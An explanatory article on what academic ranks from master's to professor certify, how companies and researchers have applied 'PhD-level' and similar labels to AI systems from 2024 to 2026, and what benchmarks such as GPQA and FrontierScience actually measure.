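# Master's, PhD, postdoc, professor: academic ranks as a measure of AI, and whether AI can do scientific research

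## What do academic ranks certify in people?

Academic ranks are the usual stages of a researcher's university career: master's student, doctoral student, postdoc (a researcher who has a doctorate but does not yet work independently) and professor. Companies, scientists and journalists now use these ranks to describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most often with the phrase "PhD-level". The meaning of that phrase depends on what a PhD (doctor of philosophy, the most common doctorate) shows about a person who has one.

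A PhD mostly shows that the holder has completed one piece of original research, with help, and defended it before experts in the field. The holder also knows a great deal, but knowledge alone does not earn the degree. Public bodies in Europe have defined what each rank stands for. They wrote the definitions to compare people across countries and employers, so the wording is fairly exact about what a person at each rank can do.

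### The master's degree and the doctorate

The European Qualifications Framework (EQF) is an eight-level scale that the European Union set up in 2008 and revised in 2017, so that an employer in one country can judge a diploma from another. It grades what a person "knows, understands and is able to do", according to the EU's Europass page *The European Qualifications Framework*. European education ministers had already agreed in 2005 on a parallel scheme of three cycles, which EHEA's *Qualification Frameworks* identifies as bachelor's, master's and doctorate. The master's corresponds to EQF level 7 and the doctorate to level 8, the highest.

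Each level has three headings. The entries below condense the wording of Europass' *Description of the eight EQF levels*.

| | Level 7 (master's) | Level 8 (doctorate) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Highly specialised knowledge", some of it at the forefront of a field, as a basis for original thinking or research | "Knowledge at the most advanced frontier of a field" and where fields meet |
| Skills | Specialised problem-solving, "to develop new knowledge and procedures" and to combine knowledge from different fields | The most advanced techniques, to solve critical problems and "to extend and redefine existing knowledge" |
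| Responsibility and autonomy | Managing work that is complex, unpredictable and in need of new strategies | "Substantial authority, innovation, autonomy, scholarly and professional integrity", and sustained commitment to new ideas |

The two levels differ least in the first row, since a master's graduate already knows part of the frontier. A person at level 7 has the skills that research needs, while a person at level 8 can use them to change what a field accepts as true. Integrity also first appears at level 8. A written examination can test the first row fairly well, but the other two require evidence of work the person has done.

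*Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020), from the Quality Assurance Agency for UK Higher Education (QAA), explains how universities get that evidence. Every UK doctorate, whatever its form, requires an original contribution to knowledge. The candidate usually spends several years on one major project under a supervisor, passes regular progress reviews, submits a thesis and defends it in an oral examination. There are normally at least two examiners, including at least one from outside the university. Some candidates also take taught modules, which they must pass to reach the next stage of the programme but which do not necessarily count towards the degree. The length of the thesis matters little. A mathematician may submit a short thesis built around one elegant result, while a thesis in a more discursive subject may run to 100,000 words.

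A doctorate requires a contribution and its defence, but not necessarily courses. In a less common route, some British universities award the degree for papers the candidate has already published, and may not require a formal programme of study. The candidate must still write a commentary that ties the papers together and sit an oral examination.

The national descriptor for doctorates, reproduced in the UK Council for Graduate Education's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires a contribution that would "satisfy peer review", the scrutiny by other specialists that precedes publication in a journal. Holders should also be able to design and run a project, "to adjust the project design in the light of unforeseen problems", and to make informed judgements when the data are incomplete. Australia's University of New England, in its *PhD examination criteria*, requires examiners to consider whether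 the candidate chose suitable methods, justified them and applied them properly. Examiners must also consider whether the candidate has "in fact" tested the research question, presumably because some theses do not.

A doctorate typically certifies ability on the evidence of one supervised project in one narrow field. A doctorate in plant physiology gives an employer good reason to think that the holder could learn to run a study in soil science, but it doesn't prove that they could.

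### From doctoral student to professor

The EQF stops at the doctorate. For the ranks above it, the European Commission's *Towards a European Framework for Research Careers* (2011) divides researchers into four profiles, R1 to R4. The EU's member governments restated these profiles in the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 18 December 2023 on a European framework* (2023), with examples of job titles for each.

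An R1, or First Stage Researcher, does research under supervision, usually as a doctoral student. The Commission expects these researchers to understand their field well, produce data under supervision, analyse new and complex ideas critically and explain their results to colleagues. The Council of the European Union says the goal of this stage is to nurture "flexibility of thought, creativity, and intellectual autonomy" through an original and concrete project.

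An R2, or Recognised Researcher, has a doctorate or equivalent experience but has "not yet established a significant level of independence" in developing research, attracting funding or leading a group. Postdocs are in this category. The Commission ties R2 to the completion of EQF level 8 and expects everything on the R1 list, plus mastery of the field's research methods, the ability to conceive and carry out a substantial programme of research "with integrity", and an original contribution that extends the frontier of knowledge. The Council wants the postdoc to be a transitional stage in which researchers develop further on the way to a longer-term career.

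Researchers become independent at R3 (Established Researcher), where they develop research alone, win funding for it and lead a group. Assistant and associate professors are typical examples. An R3 "identifies research problems and opportunities", selects the methods, takes the lead in joint projects and publishes as lead author. A postdoc can already conceive a programme of research, but R3 is the first profile that explicitly includes finding problems worth a programme.

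Full professors are the usual academic example of R4, the Leading Researcher, whom peers recognise as leading the field. The Commission looks for breakthroughs, critical judgement about which research to do and how, and "a strategic vision on the future of the research field". It also lists skill at managing and developing other people as desirable. Under the Council's charter for researchers, R3s and R4s must act as supervisors, mentors and project coordinators, and every R1 and R2 should have a clearly identified person to turn to. A professor is therefore responsible for more than their own experiments, and is partly at fault if they approve a question that was never worth asking and a student spends three years on it.

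The European Commission's criteria for ranks above R2 add very little further knowledge of the field. A full professor may well know less than a postdoc about the newest laboratory technique, and the definitions don't rule this out. A master's graduate differs from a beginner mostly in knowledge, and a doctorate adds an original contribution made under supervision. The ranks above the doctorate measure how far other people trust someone to choose the questions and to be responsible for a group. Some of the criteria, such as an international reputation, are not abilities, which is one reason a rank transfers badly to a machine.

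Careers and job titles do not always fit these profiles neatly. The Council warns that the profiles are not necessarily stages of a career, and the Commission notes that a researcher may remain an R3 throughout and that nobody should use the descriptors as "tick boxes". The Council's examples list reader, a senior British post, under both R3 and R4, and variants of the title "professor" also span the two. The examples do not include master's students. QAA notes that some British candidates start a doctorate with only a bachelor's degree.

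Someone who calls a piece of work "PhD-level" may mean that a doctoral student could do it as an exercise, or that it would earn the doctorate, which is a much higher standard. A student in the first month of a doctorate is an R1 and a graduate is an R2, and the degree certifies what the student does in between.

### The seven steps of a research project

The parts of research are scattered across the official definitions. Put in order, they form about seven steps, which a small invented project can illustrate. In this example, a doctoral student in botany lives in a town that has replaced its orange street lamps with white ones.

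1. Choosing a question. The student notices in late November that the trees beside the new lamps still have leaves. She could ask a dozen things about this. With her supervisor she settles on one that she can answer in the time she has: does lamplight delay leaf fall?

2. Finding what is known. She reads earlier work on trees and artificial light, to learn whether someone has already answered her question, which species they used and where they ran into trouble. She finds several studies of when buds open in spring and hardly any of autumn.

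3. Designing the study. She picks thirty lime trees beside lamps and thirty in an unlit park, plans to photograph each one every week, and decides before the first photograph what will count as a bare tree.

4. Carrying it out. Ten weeks give her 600 photographs. On average the trees beside the lamps go bare nine days later than the trees in the park.

5. Checking it. A second person, who does not know which trees stood near lamps, scores the photographs again and gets the same answer. Then the student hangs thermometers in both places and finds that the street is two degrees warmer than the park. Warmth can also keep leaves on a tree, so her comparison cannot separate the effect of the light from the effect of the heat.

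6. Changing course when it fails. Another thousand photographs of the same trees would not help. She persuades the town to put shades on every other lamp along a single street, so that in the second autumn lit and unlit trees stand in the same air. The gap shrinks to three days, and with only twelve trees in each group she cannot rule out chance.

7. Reporting and defending it. She writes up both autumns, including the flawed one, and claims a possible small effect that needs a larger study. In the oral examination someone asks whether the trees on that street are all the same age, and she has to answer on the spot.

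After the fourth step she had a clean result, a large sample and a striking number. She could have written a paper that looked finished but whose main claim had no support. The fifth and sixth steps took her a year and left her with a weaker finding that she can defend. The British descriptor's line about unforeseen problems and the Australian examiners' question about whether the candidate really tested anything both concern steps like these.

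People of different ranks do different parts of this work. A supervisor often supplies or narrows a doctoral student's question, and in Britain's engineering doctorate, according to QAA, the industrial partner sets the topic. The student does most of the reading, the design and the long middle stages. The professor may never look at a photograph, but decides whether leaf fall is worth two autumns of someone's time and is the person most likely to ask about the temperature. A failed check sends the researcher back to the design, and sometimes to the question, so a project can be strong on six of the seven steps and still fail.

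### Terms for AI systems and their tests

Six terms recur when people test AI systems on work of this kind. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or plans in reply to a prompt, the user's written request. A student could ask one why trees drop their leaves and get an explanation in seconds. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, files and code execution, to work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Given the 600 photographs, an agent could write a program to score them, run it, find a mistake in the output and try again.

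The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the working loop. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a test result measures the model and the harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A simple one might have two hundred questions on plant physiology, each with one correct answer. The expert baseline is the score that human specialists reached on the same benchmark. If botanists averaged 65% on those questions and a model got 70%, the model would have beaten the expert baseline. The significance of that result would depend on who the botanists were, how long they had, and whether they could look things up.

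A task like designing the leaf study has many good solutions, so questions with one correct answer cannot cover it. Testers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies one at a time. One criterion might give a point to any plan that compares lit and unlit trees at the same temperature. The student's first design would not have earned that point.

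## Who describes AI by academic rank, and what do they mean?

The people who describe AI by academic rank include executives whose companies sell the systems, investors, journalists, and professors who have tried the systems on problems of their own. The best-known statements date from 2024 to 2026. The scale from master's student through doctoral student and postdoc to professor combines many people's remarks, and nobody seems to have designed it. Most speakers use only one or two of the ranks.

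Someone who calls a system "PhD-level" may be making a claim about answers, tasks or jobs. The weakest claim is that the system can answer questions that a person with a PhD can answer, such as why trees drop their leaves. A stronger claim is that it can finish a piece of work that a supervisor or employer would give to such a person, such as scoring the botany student's 600 photographs and working out whether the trees beside the lamps went bare later. The strongest claim is that it could fill the person's post. It would then have to run the whole leaf study, including the redesign after the first autumn, without anyone telling it what to do next.

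Exam results can support a claim that an AI answers questions at a given academic rank, and a finished piece of work can support a claim that it does tasks at that rank. A claim that it can do the job needs a record of work over months or years, like the one an employer would want from a human applicant. People who describe AI by rank seldom say which of these claims they are making, and several of them have a financial interest in how listeners interpret it.

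### School years as a measure of progress, 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently founded an investment firm focused on AI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He then added up the causes of the improvement. Computing power roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms contributed about as much again, for a combined tenfold gain every year. He also counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model make better use of its abilities, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. He expected all three trends to continue and to produce another jump of the same size by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his prediction that this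 jump would probably "take us to models that can outperform PhDs".

Anyone can extend the growth of computing power on a graph because it has a unit, but schooling has none. It isn't clear that the distance from high-schooler to PhD equals the distance from preschooler to high-schooler, or that a tenfold increase in computing power produces the same amount of progress along each. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called even the starting point, GPT-4 as a bright high-schooler, a "leap of faith". The higher levels also require something different. Pupils move through school mainly by getting older and passing exams, and GPT-4 was good at exams. But a model could keep improving at exams for years without making the original contribution that a doctorate requires.

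Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used almost the same scale that month in a talk at Dartmouth College. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said the next couple of years would bring "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". When asked for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

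The college's own account of the talk, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), kept the limit to specific tasks. Tom's Guide quoted Murati's sentence in full in *ChatGPT could be smarter than your professor in the next 2 years*, but told readers that it meant "something as intelligent as a professor" within two years. Murati had made a claim about tasks, or perhaps only about answers, whereas a professor is a person who holds a post two ranks above a new PhD. A columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, wished that the moderator had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" even means.

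Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had no model to sell, gave a far more specific rank that September. He had tried OpenAI's new model, o1, on a difficult problem in complex analysis. In comments quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024), Tao said that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution if he gave it a lot of hints, but that it did not come up with the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one.

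Tao was describing one supervised task, and he said how good a student he meant. Hardly anyone else specifies this, although the best and worst students in a doctoral programme differ enormously. He also described how much help the model needed, which a professor would want to know before taking on a student.

OpenAI later used this lukewarm assessment by an independent mathematician in its promotion. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's site in March 2026, begins its account of "Tao's journey" with the remark. As a contrast, the account ends with Tao telling a conference that current models are "ready for primetime".

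### Experts for sale, 2025

In March 2025 the news site The Information reported, based on what investors had heard from OpenAI, that the company was planning to sell agents in three price tiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees* gives the monthly prices: $2,000 for an agent aimed at "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for one that develops software, and $20,000 for a PhD-level research assistant. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was positioning the agents as direct replacements for highly paid specialists, which is a claim about jobs. The top tier's price, $240,000 a year, makes sense only if a buyer compares it with a salary.

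Public claims grew broader that summer. In July Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, called its latest version "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked three generations of the company's models at a briefing. His ranking differs from the two given the year before.

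| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Preschooler | | Smart high-schooler | Better than PhDs, probably by 2027 |
| Murati, June 2024 | | Toddler | Smart high-school student | PhD level for specific tasks, in about 18 months |
| Altman, August 2025 | | High-school student | College student | GPT-5: PhD-level expert in any topic |

Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler in her talk, and Altman later compared it to a high-school student in his briefing, though it was an old model by then. Aschenbrenner had already compared GPT-2, an older and weaker system, to a preschooler, which ranks above Murati's toddler. These comparisons are impressions, as Altman acknowledged when he said GPT-3 "sort of felt" to him like a high-school student. The three scales agree on very little except that each gives its highest rank to a model that is new or still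 to come.

At the GPT-5 launch, Altman moved within a few sentences from describing a model that answers questions to describing one that does something close to a job. He said talking to GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", as Tangermann quotes him in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. "But it's not only asking, though", he went on, according to a transcript on Coconote. GPT-5 could also "do stuff for you", such as write a whole computer program, or plan a party and order the supplies. He described this as having "an entire team of PhD level experts in your pocket". He had used the same image at a press briefing the day before, IEEE Spectrum reported.

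Altman never explicitly said that GPT-5 could do a scientist's job, but a listener could easily think so, because firms employ teams of experts to do more than answer questions. His examples did not support that conclusion. Planning a party doesn't require a doctorate, and answering a question well doesn't show that an expert can run a project.

OpenAI made a much narrower claim in writing. Its *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said that the model was comparable to or better than experts in "roughly half the cases", on tasks from more than 40 occupations. That's a respectable result, because an expert would also match or beat an equally good colleague about half the time, or somewhat more often if ties are common. But the occupations included sales and logistics, where few tasks require a PhD. Altman was also more careful when he had longer to talk, in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Sam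 Altman shows me GPT 5*. He praised GPT-5 for expert tasks that last between three minutes and an hour, far less than the years a doctorate takes, and called it "quite limited" in other respects.

OpenAI had reasons to prefer the bolder version. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025), the company was worth $300 billion, and it was competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI for customers. Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that AI systems had not yet become really profitable, and that companies feared the bubble would burst if they let the hype fade. She thought the launch might be "mostly marketing". A motive to exaggerate would explain why Altman chose the phrase, but GPT-5 could still be a good product.

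### Graduate students, interns and professors, 2026

In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review that the latest models were "no longer just better than 90% of grad students" but "really at the frontier of human abilities". According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, his evidence was GPQA, a test of science questions written by PhD-level experts. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 scored 92% on it, against an expert baseline of 70%.

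Weil bases his claim about graduate students on how well a model answers questions, which is a small part of what graduate students do. An average score for experts also can't show what share of graduate students the model beats. The score is relevant to Murati's forecast, though. Her year and a half ended in December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so she was right almost to the month if she meant answering questions. She never named the tasks, so nobody can check whether she was right about anything more.

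In October 2025, Weil and other senior OpenAI staff had announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. They deleted their posts after mathematicians pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers. In the January interview, Weil was more cautious about discovery than about rank, saying he did not think models were ready to make groundbreaking discoveries and that OpenAI's aim was to speed up science. By June, he was talking to the venture-capital firm a16z about how models go beyond existing human knowledge (Weil, 2026, *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge*). The firm introduced him as OpenAI's former vice president of science.

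In July 2026, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that another OpenAI employee, a researcher, thought the model was better at AI research than most human interns. OpenAI also calls one of its own milestones "research intern". Many interns at AI companies are doctoral students, so "intern" is less of a step down from "PhD-level expert in anything" than it sounds. The researcher had presumably worked with some of these interns, which makes the comparison more credible than one with PhD holders in every field.

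The boldest claim came from Alexander Kustov, an associate professor at the University of Notre Dame who studies public opinion on immigration. In March 2026 he wrote on X that AI "can already do social science research better than most professors with PhDs". According to The News International's *AI is changing academic research and surpassing PhD scholars*, he argues that AI can write papers good enough for leading journals and that producing a manuscript now takes roughly $100 and a few hours of prompting. The article's examples include Tibor Rutar, a sociologist at the University of Maribor who produced a paper of publishable quality from prompts alone, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who said that Anthropic's model Claude could write a high-quality paper in political theory within hours.

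Kustov's evidence is about writing papers, but his claim is about the people who do it for a living. The evidence may not support the claim if a professor's work consists of more than papers. Karpf replied in *Can AI replace social science researchers* that Kustov was "not entirely wrong" and that the peer-reviewed article was probably finished as the main unit of academic production. But he also took Kustov's essay to be about how well AI produces such articles, texts of 6,000 to 8,000 words. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth whom The News International also quotes, expects AI to take over literature reviews and peer review, and says the "real science" is in the research question, the advance plan for the analysis, and the analysis itself.

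The European definitions of a professor support Karpf and Westwood, because they emphasize choosing research questions and taking responsibility for other people's research. Kustov may still be right about most professors' papers. A fair comparison would need papers by both AI and professors, and judges who did not know which were which. His examples come largely from people reporting on their own experiments.

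None of these speakers uses the word "postdoc". General readers may not know what a postdoc is, and a postdoc differs from a recent doctoral graduate mostly in experience and career stage. "Professor" is also rare in the companies' own statements. OpenAI's executives go no higher than "PhD", and the comparisons to a professor came from a journalist and a professor.

### Why speakers choose a rank

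Ranks are popular because a lay audience already understands them. Few people could say whether 92% on GPQA is impressive, but almost everyone has some idea of how a college student differs from an expert with a doctorate. Altman described three generations of models this way in only two or three sentences.

A sequence of ranks also implies a trend. If last year's system was in high school and this year's has a PhD, the audience will expect something more advanced next year. How fast progress seems depends heavily on where the speaker starts. Murati and Altman were describing the same company's products, but she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and he compared it to a high-school student. The climb from GPT-3 to a PhD therefore covers almost a whole education in her version and roughly the last third in his.

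Investors and customers can infer a price from an academic rank. An agent priced at $20,000 a month sounds absurd when described as software, but less so when described as a research scientist. The comparison holds only while the seller can charge for the value of the work instead of the cost of running the program. At Kustov's $100 a manuscript, the monthly fee for OpenAI's proposed research assistant would have paid for 200 papers. Both figures are rough, but such a wide gap suggests that the human salary for a rank is a poor guide to what the software will cost.

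Academics who supervise students have a more practical reason. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz explains that he wanted to find prompts like the instructions one would give "a talented G2", a second-year graduate student. Tao's comparison worked in a similar way. For someone who has advised dozens of students, the rank is shorthand for how much to explain, how large a task to set and how closely to check the result. It is more useful to other supervisors than to people who have never had a student.

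### Hassabis's objection

In September 2025, a month after the launch of GPT-5, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, criticized competitors for calling their systems "PhD intelligences". "I think that's nonsense", he told the All-In Summit, a conference run by a technology podcast. He granted that the systems had some PhD-level capabilities, but said that general intelligence would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* has the fuller quotation.

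His main evidence was that chatbots still made mistakes in high-school mathematics and simple counting if a user phrased a question a certain way. He also said they could not keep learning and lacked great scientists' ability to spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. He expected general intelligence to take another five to ten years and perhaps one or two breakthroughs. In a later conversation, transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he used the term "jagged intelligences" for systems that are at PhD level in some things and "not even high school level" in others.

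Hassabis was criticising a rival's advertising, so he is no more independent than Altman. But his criticism also applied to his own products. Tangermann points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 invented facts much as GPT-5 did. An executive gains less by criticising all current systems than by criticising only a competitor's.

Taken literally, Hassabis's standard is too strict, because no human performs at PhD level in every field. A botanist with a doctorate may know nothing about contract law. She can count, though, and her colleagues don't need to check. People usually learn hard skills on top of easy ones, so a doctorate is good evidence that its holder can also do simple things. With the chatbots of 2025, success on a hard problem gave no such assurance about an easy one. Newer models may no longer make the mistakes Hassabis had in mind, but someone has to test each model to find out.

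Weil contradicted Hassabis on another point four months later. He said GPT-5.2 could "bring together analogies from other, unrelated fields", which is almost the same ability that Hassabis had found missing. They were talking about different models, so both could have been right. But Weil's reason was that the model had read nearly every paper of the past 30 years. That much reading supplies material for analogies between fields, but a scientist would still have to check whether the analogies were any good.

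## What do the tests behind "PhD-level" measure?

Kevin Weil cited a score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, as evidence that OpenAI's models were better than 90% of graduate students. GPQA has done more than any other test to support the phrase "PhD-level", and its full name, Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, includes a rank. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in November 2023. Other groups have since written harder tests, some of which require long written answers, and most of their descriptions also mention a stage of education or research.

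### How GPQA works

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, so the web helped them very little, which is what "Google-proof" means.

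The outsiders were PhD candidates in other subjects, according to From the New World, a newsletter. The two groups therefore had similar academic ranks, but they scored 31 points apart. "PhD-level" on GPQA means the level of someone with a doctorate in the subject of each question.

Most published scores come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the expert validators answered each of these questions correctly, and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule removes easy questions and many that are ambiguous or wrong.

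Keeping the questions that experts got right also inflates those experts' scores on the subset, which makes the human scores hard to use. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. OpenAI compares its models with a baseline of 70%, but sources disagree about its origin. UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* credits 69.7% to the original paper, while *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites OpenAI for it. Other testers compare models' scores on Diamond with the experts' 65% on the full set. A model that scored 75% would be above the 65% and 70% baselines but below the 81.3% one.

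### Scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that the best score from the company's models rose from 39% to 92% in two years. Independent runs provide scores for the years between and after.

| Model | Date | GPQA score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% | Vals AI |
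| o1 | Late 2024 | 73% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96% | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's launch table, which the software company Vellum summarises. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* supports it with independent runs of the same model at two settings, which scored 96.3% and 96.1%. These were still the top scores in late October 2026.

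There may not be many more GPQA scores. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores have reached the top of the scale, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA among its legacy tests. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. Less than two questions separate the first and third models in Vals AI's final ranking, so the order of the top three is almost meaningless.

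A model's score also depends on how testers run it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured GPT-5.1 at 65%, which is below OpenAI's expert baseline. Vals AI got 87% from the same model on the same questions, far above that baseline. GPT-5.1 finished the institute's whole test in about two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes, which suggests that GPT-5.1 did very little reasoning before it answered.

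LabIndex reports that about 8% of the Diamond questions may also be invalid, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That would be about 16 of the 198 questions, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about eight. If the estimate is right, Astra must give the official answer to at least roughly eight invalid questions. It may infer the answer the question writer intended, or the answers may have been in its training data. The estimate could also be too high.

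Questions from a test this old may have leaked. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) avoids even paraphrasing individual questions because of this risk, but Vals AI prints one in full, with its four options. A few leaked questions can't explain a rise from 39% to 96%, but they make the last few percentage points less impressive.

### Correcting for guessing

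A person who knows nothing about chemistry will still get about a quarter of GPQA's chemistry questions right. To remove those lucky answers, suppose that a test-taker knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The guesses succeed one time in four, so:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25

Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-4 this is (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.19. On a 100-question test, it would answer 19 correctly without guessing and guess the other 81, getting about 20 of those right, for a total of 39.

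| Test-taker | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 19% |
| Experts, full set | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, OpenAI's baseline | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 95% |

The correction matters most for GPT-4. Its raw score was more than half of the 70% baseline, but after the correction it has less than a third of the experts' score and only slightly more than outsiders with a search engine. The raw scores therefore understate the progress since then. Astra's score hardly changes, because a test-taker who gets almost every question right has little need to guess.

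The formula widens every gap between test-takers by a third, so their order stays the same. It doesn't make the human baselines comparable with the model scores, because the 65% and the 34% come from the full set and the model scores come from Diamond.

*k* also doesn't measure knowledge exactly, because few people guess blindly. A chemist who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance between the other two, so the formula overestimates how much she knows. It underestimates the knowledge of someone who does worse than chance by falling for a cleverly written wrong answer. Models can also lose points for reasons unrelated to science. Epoch AI notes that a model gets no credit if it doesn't give its answer in the required format, and that some models score below 25% as a result.

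### Does GPQA test reasoning or recall?

Vals AI says GPQA's questions "require deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search". The newsletter From the New World says this is plainly wrong, and that the way Rein and his colleagues built the test proves it. They wanted questions that clever people from other fields could not answer. The newsletter argues that these outsiders would have done better if reasoning were enough, so GPQA must test "highly specific domain expertise". It criticises Anthropic in particular for presenting GPQA as a reasoning test.

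The argument shows that reasoning alone is not enough, but reasoning may still be necessary. A question can require both a fact that few people know and several steps of reasoning from that fact to the answer.

Testers often give a model a few solved examples before the test, and two of those that Vals AI prints require different kinds of knowledge. In one, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the test-taker must say what she means. She means that they have similar polarities, so a common method of separating them leaves them in the same place. Anyone who has worked in such a laboratory knows the phrase, but even a brilliant physicist probably doesn't. In the other, one person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive gene, and the test-taker must find the share of healthy carriers. This takes a formula from introductory genetics and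 a short calculation. The gene's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 0.05, so the share of carriers is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 38 in 400.

The four answer options sometimes make a question easier. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a physics question about the energy difference between two states. Any value well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts would be correct, but only one option is that large. A test-taker can make a rough estimate and choose the largest number, while a researcher designing the measurement would have no options to choose from.

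Experiments with models don't settle whether GPQA tests memory or reasoning. If it were purely a test of memory, more time to reason should make little difference. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% with extended reasoning and 80% without it, and Grok 4 Fast scored 85% with it and 62% without. But one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower with extended reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that asking models to reason step by step does not consistently help on GPQA, although it says that many of the questions need more than recall. The benefit seems to depend on the subject. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models gained a lot from step-by-step solutions in physics, but still lagged in chemistry and biology.

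*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) calls what GPQA tests "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which is probably the fairest label. The physics questions lean towards calculation, and some of the others towards facts only a specialist would know. GPQA mostly covers the knowledge in the European definition of a doctorate, and only some of the problem-solving.

### FrontierScience

OpenAI released its own test, FrontierScience, in December 2025, partly because GPQA had become too easy. The test has two tracks, Olympiad and Research. OpenAI has published 100 problems from the first and 60 from the second, and has kept several hundred others private.

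Former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote the first track. Each problem has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or the name of a molecule. For the Research track, 45 scientists wrote problems in their own fields. The public set has equal numbers of these problems in physics, chemistry and biology. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the problems as tasks that a PhD researcher might meet during a project and that would take at least three to five hours. At least two other experts reviewed each one. Some of the 45 writers were doctoral candidates, who don't have a PhD yet, though OpenAI calls the group "PhD scientists".

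A Research answer can earn up to ten points under a rubric, and seven or more count as a success. One problem is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its structure and behaviour, and how a chemist could make such changes. One point is for explaining why the traditional one-step method gives the chemist little control, and another is for describing a newer reaction and how the size of nearby ions affects it. OpenAI's sample answer is fluent and has tidy headings, but it earns only the first of these points. A chemist who had read about the newer reaction would have a big advantage over one who tried to reason it out, so the dispute over recall applies here too.

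GPT-5.2 had the top result on both tracks, with 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research, where the older GPT-5 tied with it. The 25% is the share of Research problems on which the model scored at least seven points. A model that earned six on every problem would score zero, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 knew a quarter of the material. The scores are almost a year old and several models have come out since, so they shouldn't be used to judge what GPT-6 can do.

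The test's writers discarded or revised problems that OpenAI's internal models already solved, and the company expects this to bias the results against its own models. But another OpenAI model, GPT-5, marked the answers using a rubric. Wang and colleagues say its judgments did not differ meaningfully from those of people.

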